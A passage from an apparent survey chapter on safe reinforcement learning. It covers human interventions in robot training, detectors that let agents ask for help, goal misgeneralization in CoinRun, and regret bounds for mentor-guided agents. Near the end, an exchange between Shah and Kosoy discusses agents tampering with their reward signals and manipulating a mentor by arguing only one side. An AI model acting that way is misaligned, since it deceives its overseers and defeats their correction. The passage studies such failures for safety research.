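$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big),$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in progress over one step. With the researchers' threshold, a positive score triggers an intervention. If progress has been stuck at 0.3, the score is about 0.02 and the software steps in. If it has been rising by 0.01 per step to reach 0.3, the score is about −0.02 and the robot carries on. To recover, the software looks up a similar situation in a memory of earlier attempts and steers the robot towards a state from which things went well.

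On five real tasks, humans controlled 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, and average success was 88%, compared with 81%. In HIL-SERL, the method from the 2024 study of real robots mentioned earlier, the operator makes all the corrections.

Later in 2026, *UniIntervene++* reduced human control much further. Its software learns during training to choose between letting the robot's policy act, guiding the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and running a hand-structured program for the task. Too much help could hide whether the robot has learned anything, so the system regularly withholds help for a short period and lengthens that period when the robot does well.

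Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. In the longest run, they steered for about 24 seconds in 131 minutes. But software still helped during most of the other steps, with 56% of all steps assisted. When the researchers removed the task program in two tasks without allowing human help, success fell to zero. Some of the saving therefore comes from an engineer's work before training, which the share of human-controlled steps does not include.

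### Is most human effort spent on preventing accidents?

Deng and colleagues argue that people mostly step in because a robot is getting nowhere, and only occasionally because it is about to do damage. If they are right, better blockers that prevent damage would save little human work, and researchers should concentrate on robots that get stuck.

They did not count the reasons for takeovers, so their evidence is indirect. Their system cut human control by 57%, while a competing system that tried to predict failures cut it by only 28%. But the competing system's failure detector worked poorly, particularly on towel folding, so the comparison doesn't show that preventing failures matters less.

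The results for *UniIntervene++* are better evidence. Automated help replaced almost 99% of the steps that people controlled under HIL-SERL, and the remaining human takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the robot moved into unsafe states. This fits the idea that most *steering* is routine correction, at least for tasks such as wiping a whiteboard or inserting a USB plug, where little can go badly wrong.

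WHIRL's drawer task suggests the opposite. The operator was not allowed to help a robot just because it was slow, yet without the world model they still controlled 11% of steps at the end of training. These takeovers were not for lack of progress, though dropping an object or leaving the workspace is not necessarily a catastrophe. The proportion probably varies a great deal between tasks.

Counting only the steps a person controls also understates the human time needed to prevent accidents. Helping to fold a towel can take hundreds of steps, while blocking a dangerous action may take one, even if the person has to watch throughout, as in Pong. Automating routine corrections can save a lot of tiring work, but the operator can leave only if the software also handles the rare dangerous cases.

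### Choosing between the model and the robot

Judging imagined behaviour is better when a real mistake would be unacceptable and good recordings already exist. The person can work away from the machine, take breaks, and examine situations that nobody should create on purpose. This approach depends on a world model that stays accurate for the whole clip. DROPJ's clips lasted 20 steps in a game with simple physics. Yin and colleagues found that errors built up too quickly when they imagined several steps for the robot hand, so WHIRL predicts only one step.

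Learning from takeovers suits tasks that depend on fine contact, where failures have minor consequences and a person has to be present anyway. It is a poor way to learn about catastrophes, because each useful label requires the real robot to get close to one and the operator to react in time.

The operator has more time to react if the robot shows its plans. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator can inspect the robot's upcoming movement and take over before it happens. Each takeover pairs the movement the robot had planned with the one the human made instead, and the robot trains on these pairs. Robots that learned from these early corrections made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots that learned from corrections made after a mistake.

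## Testing the agent in new situations and having it call for help

A human who supervises training sees only the situations that come up during training, so somebody has to test the agent in new situations before the human leaves. In 2019, researchers at Oxford found that agents with perfect training records still moved into lava in new levels of simple games. An agent that recognised unfamiliar situations could call the human back, but in later experiments sophisticated methods of recognising them did no better than asking for help at random.

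### Keeping some environments out of training

Researchers usually train the agent in one set of environments, then switch learning off and test it in another. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game that makes this easy because a program generates each level from a number. The player starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle.

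A perfect training record is weak evidence that an agent will avoid lava on new levels, because a network trained on ten levels can memorise a safe route through each without learning to avoid lava in general.

New levels can also be too similar to the old ones. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) compared two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. The first agent trained only in mazes where a sand floor meant the reward was on the left and a grass floor meant it was on the right. The second trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position. Both found the reward about 99% of the time when the floor and reward were paired as in the first agent's training. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, the second agent still found it, but the first found a reward on the left only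 54% of the time, little better than chance.

A thousand new mazes with the same link between floor and reward would not have exposed the first agent's flaw. The tester has to vary the floor and the reward separately, which requires suspecting that the floor matters. A later section discusses how many tests are enough.

### The 2019 study: fewer catastrophes in a small grid

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, began with five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava. In the harder version, it saw only the nearby cells and had to uncover the rest of the map. The researchers classed running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

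The basic agent was model-free and estimated the return for each action. Even after training on 1,000 grids, it sometimes entered the lava in new ones. The researchers tried two main remedies:

- An ensemble of nine separately trained networks, which chose the action with the highest average estimate.
- A blocker. If it rejected an action, the agent tried its next-best one, and the episode ended if the blocker rejected them all.

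Both methods reduced catastrophes in new grids, even when the agent had trained on only a few. In one example, one network alone would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average of all nine networks favoured a safe move.

The blocker learned from the agent's own accidents, which did no harm in a simulation, and no human took part. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the basic agent, probably because the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

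### The same idea in CoinRun

Kenton and colleagues then removed every obstacle from CoinRun except the lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging, did not significantly reduce catastrophes in new levels, though it helped slightly after training on 10 levels.

The researchers suspected that the type of danger explained the difference. In the grid, the agent enters the lava one step after the mistake, so every catastrophe is local. In CoinRun, the agent jumps, cannot change course enough in the air to avoid the lava, and lands in it a few steps later. This explanation is plausible, but the CoinRun agents also used a different learning algorithm, a different kind of network and a smaller ensemble, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

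They next asked whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall, so that the agent could call a human. Each of the five agents had a network that estimated the value of the current state, meaning the return it expected from there. The researchers combined the mean $\mu$ of these estimates and their standard deviation $\sigma$ into a danger score:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma.$$

The agent calls for help when $U$ exceeds a threshold. In an invented example with $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, low values and disagreement both raise $U$. If all five networks estimate 4, $U$ is −4. If three estimate 4 and the other two estimate −3 and −4, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 3.7, and $U$ rises to about 2.7.

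Researchers often judge such a score by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots dangers caught against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On 1,000 new levels, disagreement clearly improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, which were harder in general, and for agents trained on 25 or more levels.

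A one-step warning is almost useless in CoinRun because the agent is already falling by then. A human would need the warning before the jump. The study is evidence that ensemble disagreement contains information about danger, but that information was best when it was too late to act on it.

### Driving carefully in an unfamiliar car

An agent can also respond to uncertainty by being more careful. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a person who drives a rental car slowly and takes wide turns until they know how it handles. Its method, CARL, first trains an ensemble of dynamics models in many varied simulations, where accidents do no harm. In one task, the car's width changes between attempts and the agent isn't told what it is, so the ensemble learns a range of possible outcomes for each action.

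In the new environment, the agent plans with model predictive control (MPC) and keeps updating its models. One of CARL's two versions scores an action sequence by averaging only the worst half of its predicted outcomes. Suppose the models predict rewards of 13, 12, 11 and −8 for a tight turn, and 8, 7, 5 and 4 for a wide one. The tight turn has the higher overall average, 7 against 6, but its worst two outcomes average 1.5, compared with 4.5 for the wide turn, so this version chooses the wide turn.

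The other version penalises predicted catastrophes directly. It chooses the action sequence $A$ with the highest

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the average predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To find $g(A)$, the software works out what share of the models predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up the shares. If one model in five predicts a collision at the third step and two in five at the fourth, $g(A)$ is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Unlike MBHI, which blocks dangerous actions, CARL only puts a price on danger, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

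The simulated cars in training were between 0.05 and 0.1 wide. With a car 0.2 wide, the version with the catastrophe penalty was the only method that got round the corner. It drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every attempt. In a task with a simulated robot hand, it also dropped fewer balls than an agent without the penalty. The version that used the worst half of outcomes was less reliable, and dropped the balls more often than an agent with no caution.

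CARL's caution did not always prevent failure in new situations. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the training poles were between 0.4 and 0.8 long. With poles of 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every attempt, and CARL's only advantage was keeping the pole up for longer. In familiar conditions, its caution slightly reduced the reward in the pole and car tasks.

CARL's varied training partly addresses the problem of Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, where the networks all made the same mistake. Networks trained on many surfaces would be more likely to disagree. But an engineer has to think of varying the surface, just as Zhang and colleagues thought of varying the width of the car.

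### When the agent has learned the wrong goal

So far, the agent's goal has stayed the same and only the route or the machine has changed. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training. The agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

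More varied training can prevent goal misgeneralization. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect them anywhere. This works if the designers know that the goal is ambiguous or can find levels that expose the ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to train on such levels without knowing the wrong goal in advance, but the method needs a correct reward in those levels. If no level available before deployment separates the intended goal from the wrong one, the agent needs information from another source, such as a human.

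Trinh and Czempin led two studies of whether an agent can tell when to ask for help. Both trained a second agent on levels with moved coins to stand in for the human. In the first, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent that asked when it was unsure of its next action usually did so only after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did better, probably because it got help earlier.

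Czempin and colleagues continued this work in 2026. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports the results. Once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. The researchers compared how much reward each method earned for a given frequency of asking:

| Method | When the agent asks | Compared with asking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance per step | With the same small probability at every step | Among the two best |
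| Action confidence | When its most likely action has a low probability | Among the two best |
| Ensemble | When an ensemble signals uncertainty | No better |
| Anomaly detector | When the image, or the agent's internal representation of it, is unlike those from training | No better |

"Asking at random" here means deciding by chance at the start of each level whether to ask. Using a fixed chance of asking at each step is also random, but it tends to direct help to agents that are stuck, because an agent that searches for longer is more likely to ask. If the chance is 1% per step, an agent that finds the coin in 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while one that is still searching after 200 steps has an 87% chance.

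Plaut points out that asking for help after a long time without success works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were a cliff, the agent would have gone over it before asking. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

The result extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was surprisingly competitive. Simple rules based on the agent's confidence in its action significantly outperformed an anomaly detector in 10 environments. The experts were again software, so none of these experiments measured how quickly or how well a person would respond.

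### Why disagreement helped in 2019 but not in 2026

The two results are compatible because the agents were uncertain about different things. In the 2019 experiments, lava was as bad in the new levels as in training. The networks had learned to predict a low return near it, but their predictions could differ on whether a particular jump would clear it. In the 2026 experiments, the networks had little to differ on because they had all trained with the coin at the right-hand end and still predicted a high return for running there.

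Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent hardly noticed the coin. They trained two helpers on the moved-coin levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The helper that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation of the image asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Both helpers beat every practical method, so there were good moments to ask. But the agent's representation probably contained little about the coin, and a detector that relies on that representation can't use information missing from it.

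A detector that looks for erratic behaviour may miss an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 test environments. A single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target.

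The studies also measured success differently. The 2019 work tested whether a score could predict a fall in the next step, while the 2026 work tested whether a call for help led to more reward. A detector could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if its warnings came too late.

### How many calls would be false alarms

Some newer detectors are much more accurate. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested several on robot tasks that were not in their training data. The most consistent one, trained on failures from other tasks, had an AUC between 0.943 and 0.978. Another scored 0.976 on one task when trained on that task, but only 0.761 otherwise.

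Even a very accurate detector can be impractical if danger is rare. Suppose danger arises once in 100,000 steps, about as often as the careful Pong agent attempted a catastrophe, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps:

$$99{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000.$$

The human gets about 1,000 false calls for each real one, even if the detector never misses a danger. At 0.8 seconds per step, the speed in Pong, watching all 100,000 steps would take about 22 hours. If each call took 30 seconds, 1,000 calls would take about eight hours, so the detector would save time. If each took more than 80 seconds, watching everything would be quicker. People may also stop taking the calls seriously after several hundred false alarms.

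Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more dangerous steps. The next table shows this tradeoff for a detector with an AUC of 0.95, assuming that the scores for safe and dangerous steps follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | False calls per 100,000 steps | Dangers caught | False calls per real call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 85% | About 11,700 |
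| 1% | 1,000 | 50% | About 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 22% | About 450 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8% | About 120 |

At the strictest setting, the human gets only ten false calls per 100,000 steps, but the detector misses 92% of the dangers. To catch 90% of them with so few false calls, it would need an AUC of about 0.9998.

These figures count every alarm as a separate call. False alarms often come in runs, because one odd-looking scene lasts for many steps. If they came in runs of ten and each run needed one call, 1,000 false alarms would mean 100 calls. The number of calls may also fall over time if the agent learns from each answer. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, the share of steps on which an agent asks for help can shrink towards zero, as the next section explains.

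### What the agent should do while it waits

A call for help does not stop a moving machine. Plaut suggests that the agent act cautiously until the human responds, either by doing nothing or by switching to a safe fallback policy.

Doing nothing while waiting for help is fine for a robot arm at rest, but not for the slow-braking puck. Suppose the simulation runs at ten steps per second and the human needs three seconds to respond. At its top speed of 0.025 per step, a coasting puck would travel 0.75 in that time. Even if it brakes fully as soon as it calls, it needs 0.144 to stop, so it has to call before it is within 0.144 of the forbidden zone, however quickly the human responds.

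The fallback also has to work in the unfamiliar situation that triggered the call. A car that has only braked on dry roads may call for help on ice and then skid as it tries to stop. Designers can test the fallback in varied conditions, but, as with the original policy, they may fail to anticipate conditions such as ice. Slowing down earlier, as CARL's car did, shortens the stopping distance and gives the human more time to respond.

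## What can be proved about an agent that can ask for help

Researchers have proved that an agent can do almost as well as a human helper, even where some mistakes are irreparable, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. The proofs need strong assumptions, such as a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. The guaranteed saving in human time can also be small. If ten numbers describe each state, the best general bound allows about 534,000 questions in a million steps.

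### The Heaven or Hell problem

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent cannot tell which of two untried actions is good. In a simple version, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent cannot reverse its choice.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of environments to show that no algorithm can do well in both. In the first, action $a$ is safe and action $b$ leads to a trap, and in the second the reverse is true. The two look identical before the first action, so an agent must start with $a$ with the same probability $p$ in both. It enters the trap with probability $1-p$ in the first and $p$ in the second, and at least one of these is 50% or more. A learned model does not help, because its training data contains neither action.

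Every guarantee therefore needs an assumption or outside help. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because the environment resets after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms built on this assumption eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. A less obvious version of the assumption compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent in Hell counts as optimal because no action there earns any reward.

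Other researchers give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a list of dangerous actions or a policy that is certain to be safe. A third group lets the agent ask a *mentor*, a human who shows it what to do in the current state.

### Why a low average risk is not enough

Learning theory usually measures performance by *regret*, how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, here the mentor's. The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so average regret per step approaches zero.

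This is a reasonable goal for lost points but not for catastrophes. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, because $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The average risk per step can even fall while the total risk rises. For example, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps at 1% risk per step, but only a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps at 0.1% risk per step.

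Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply instead of adding. Let $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ be the probability that the agent's action at step $t$ avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities, and the regret is the gap between the mentor's product and the agent's:

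$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi^m(s_t)$ is the action the mentor would take. If the mentor's product is 0.99 and the regret is 0.02, the agent survives with probability 0.97. With a reckless mentor, low regret means very little.

The goal is for *total* regret to approach zero as run length increases. This is possible because the agent knows the run's length in advance and can be stricter about what counts as familiar when the run is long.

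In this work, a catastrophe is any irreparable error, so for the slow-braking puck it occurs as soon as the puck can no longer stop in time. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so it can learn about danger only from the mentor.

### Reusing the mentor's answers

A real agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so an answer is useful only if it also applies to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalisation*. It requires some constant $L$ such that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

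$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side compares the action the mentor would take in state $s$ with the action the mentor would take in $s'$, when both are taken in $s$. The right side is $L$ times the distance between the two states. If $L$ is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action for $s'$ in $s$ adds at most two percentage points of risk.

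In the puck example, the mentor's answers are safer to reuse if the mentor is cautious. At top speed the puck moves 0.025 per step and needs 0.144 to stop, so coasting for one more step is safe at 0.170 from the zone and fatal at 0.168. If the mentor coasts until the last safe moment, no value of $L$ is large enough, because a state where coasting is safe can be arbitrarily close to one where it is fatal. If the mentor instead always brakes once the puck is within 0.269 of the zone, the states where the mentor coasts are at least 0.1 away from those where coasting is fatal, and $L = 10$ is enough for a puck heading straight for the zone at top speed.

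The choice of distance measure also matters. Plaut gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart.

The agent does not need to know $L$ or how the measure works, but it does need the exact distance to earlier states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The practical detectors in the CoinRun experiments were far from perfect, and a small coin in a new place hardly changes the image.

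### When asking rarely is nearly certain to fail

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than $T$, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so there are environments where the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the states in advance.

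In the proof, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is divided into equal sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, and which one is independent of the other sections. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to a small peak in the middle. This satisfies local generalisation, but the agent can't use an answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another.

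Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, with $L = 1$. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the agent can only guess there. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, the peaks would be so low that the agent would have about an 88% chance of surviving even if it guessed everywhere.

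### An algorithm that can succeed

In the impossible cases, the mentor's policy switches between actions more and more often as the run gets longer. The positive result excludes these cases by assuming that the policy comes from a class that is known to the agent and simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The rules of the form "brake when closer than $c$" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single state, some value of $c$ makes the puck brake and another makes it coast, but no value makes it brake at the farther of two points and coast at the nearer.

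A finite VC dimension is enough if the states do not concentrate too heavily in small regions. If an adversary can choose every state, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Even the braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing distances at which the correct action is still uncertain.

The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a check for unfamiliar situations:

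1. The agent keeps a weight for every candidate policy, picks a policy at random according to the weights, and considers the action it proposes.
2. It looks through the stored states in which the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks for help, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
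4. On a small random share of steps it asks anyway, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently from the mentor.

Because step 2 considers only states with the same action, an unusual action in a familiar place also leads to a question.

The proof bounds the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. The random questions in step 4 ensure that the agent rarely differs from the mentor. When it differs, step 2 has found a state within $\varepsilon$ of the current one where the mentor took the same action, so by local generalisation the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The check in step 2 cannot trigger too many questions, because a bounded region can contain only a limited number of points that are more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

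Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general version of this proof. With their settings, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers for a state described by a single number are:

| | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 32,000 (3.2%) | 1 million (1%) |
| Distance $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
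| Mistakes | 32 | 100 |
| Added risk per mistake, at most | 0.001$L$ | 0.0001$L$ |
| Total added risk, at most | 0.032$L$ | 0.01$L$ |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but each adds so much less risk that the total risk falls. The agent also asks questions on a smaller share of steps. The settings in the 2024 paper gave more weight to safety, with about 100,000 questions in a million steps and a total added risk of about 0.01$L$.

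### Environments with no way back

The result so far compares the agent with the mentor only in the states that the agent reaches, so it does not count the reward the agent could have earned by reaching better states. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, almost the maximum.

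The algorithm stays the same, but local generalisation now has to hold for state transitions. Using an answer from a similar state must change the probabilities of the next state only slightly.

Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts by asking what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. One part is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the other is the loss from choosing worse actions there. The first part is the larger, because a single bad action can affect every later step. Suppose the agent's mistakes change the probabilities of where it ends up by at most $R$ in total. Each of the $T$ steps then loses at most $R$ in expected reward, so the whole run loses at most $TR$. With $n$ numbers describing the state, $R$ shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which gives

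$$T \cdot T^{-1/(2n+2)} = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The final theorem has this exponent for both the regret and the number of questions. Since the exponent is always below 1, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks a question approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreparable mistakes and no resets.

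### How little human time the bound saves

The exponent gets very close to 1 when the state is complicated. This table gives the bound for a million steps, again ignoring constants. It also gives the human's time at 0.8 seconds per answer, the speed in the Pong experiment. Watching every step at that speed would take 222 hours.

| Numbers describing the state | Exponent | Questions | Human time |
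|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 22 hours |
| 6 (the puck world) | 13/14 | 373,000 | 83 hours |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 119 hours |
| 1,024 (a 32-by-32-pixel picture) | 2049/2050 | 993,000 | 221 hours |

For the picture, the bound guarantees almost no reduction in how often the agent asks for help. Longer runs lower the bound very slowly. Bringing it down to 1% of steps takes 100 million steps for a state described by one number and $10^{44}$ steps for a state described by ten.

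The missing constants can make this worse. One of them is the greatest distance between two observed states, raised to the power $n$. If that distance is 10 and $n$ is 10, the factor is ten billion, and the bound allows far more questions than there are steps.

These bounds are upper limits, so a real agent might ask for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues call them "barely sublinear" and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The bounds are high mainly because the agent's questions have to cover a large space of states. Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, although it assumes that every mistake is recoverable. So irreparable mistakes do not seem to explain the high exponent.

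Plaut and colleagues suggest reducing the number of questions by starting with recorded data, so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole space. A learned model might also help by compressing a picture into a few numbers, which would lower $n$. But local generalisation would then have to hold for the compressed states, and world models sometimes discard the details that distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

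The theorem also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy and always answers before the agent acts. A tired person may give different answers to the same question, and a moving machine may not be able to wait for an answer.

### Guarantees without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with the option to abstain, which always earns zero. The agent already has a policy that works in a familiar situation, and the reward for following it changes only gradually as the situation becomes less familiar. The algorithm tries the policy only where an error cannot be catastrophic, and stops using it where the results are bad. Plaut explains that the region where the algorithm tries the policy grows with the length of the run.

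The method achieves sublinear regret if the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from familiar ones, the agent cannot explore safely and sublinear regret is impossible. The agent must also be able to do nothing safely, which a puck moving at full speed cannot.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent does not need to measure similarity. Instead, it starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

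- The mentor never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward the agent can achieve.
- With a probability above some minimum $q$, the mentor takes an action that is best in the long run.

Because of the first condition, anything the mentor might do is safe. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would never take that action under any one of the other hypotheses. If so, the agent delegates, meaning the mentor acts instead. The agent then updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

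The agent can solve Heaven or Hell by delegating once. In one hypothesis, action $a$ is safe and the mentor always takes it, and in the other the same is true of $b$. The agent observes which action the mentor takes and rules out the wrong hypothesis.

In general, each delegation provides information, because the agent delegates only when it is unsure what the mentor might do. The average gain is at least proportional to $\eta q$, and the agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of

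$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta q}.$$

With $N = 100$ hypotheses, $q = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the bound on delegations is about 46,000. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9.9%. Making $\eta$ ten times smaller reduces this limit to about 1% but raises the bound on delegations to 460,000.

The limit on delegations holds however long the agent runs, whereas the bound for infinitely many states keeps growing with $T$. A finite list of hypotheses contains only finite uncertainty, so the human's work can end.

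Kosoy's agent can also do better than its mentor. If all the actions are harmless, even a mentor who acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns which action is best. However, nobody can list 100 hypotheses and be sure that one of them describes a real street, and updating beliefs over a realistic list would take far too much computation.

### What delegation covers

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, questioned whether an agent falling into traps through ignorance was the main danger. Shah was more worried about an AI system that works against people and causes a catastrophe on purpose.

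Kosoy replied that most such cases also result from ignorance. An agent that tampers with its reward signal, for example, does not know that the signal no longer reflects what its designers want. The remedy is to treat every state with a corrupted signal as a trap with zero reward. The agent then avoids these states, provided that the mentor's actions never lead to them.

Shah objected that the agent would need the right hypotheses from the start, which seemed to be the hard part. The mentor might also fail to recognise a danger. In Shah's example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor does not realise the gadget is a self-replicating robot.

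Kosoy answered that a sensible mentor would not build something they did not understand, so the agent could not build it either. To keep the agent from becoming too limited, the mentor would write down their reasoning before carrying out a complicated plan, and the agent would have to give reasons that the mentor could have written. Kosoy accepted that this was not enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could present arguments for only one side.

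Shah then asked whether the method simply achieved the same thing as having a human review every action, but with less human time. Kosoy said that this more or less described the current version, with a rather conservative reviewer. On this reading, delegation can save a lot of human time, but it is only as safe as the mentor's own behaviour.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Their agent ranks the models by the probability it assigns them and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst case across these models is best.

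Here is an invented example with two routes and three models. The values lie between 0 and 1.

| World model | Belief | Value of the fast route | Value of the slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 26% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 4% | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximised the average value would take the fast route, which averages 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the slow route. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers models A and B. The lowest value under either model is 0.2 for the fast route and 0.5 for the slow one, so the agent takes the slow route.

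To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It asks for help if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's policy, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They give no bound on how long either takes. The two policies are compared from the agent's current situation, so an agent trapped where no policy can earn much reward would still meet the guarantee. Protection against irreparable mistakes has to come from a separate theorem about precedent.

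Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The theorem bounds the probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time:

$$P(\text{the agent causes } E \text{ first}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in a model identical to the real environment except that all rewards are zero forever once $E$ has happened. Until $E$ happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If $\beta$ is high enough, this model stays among those the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

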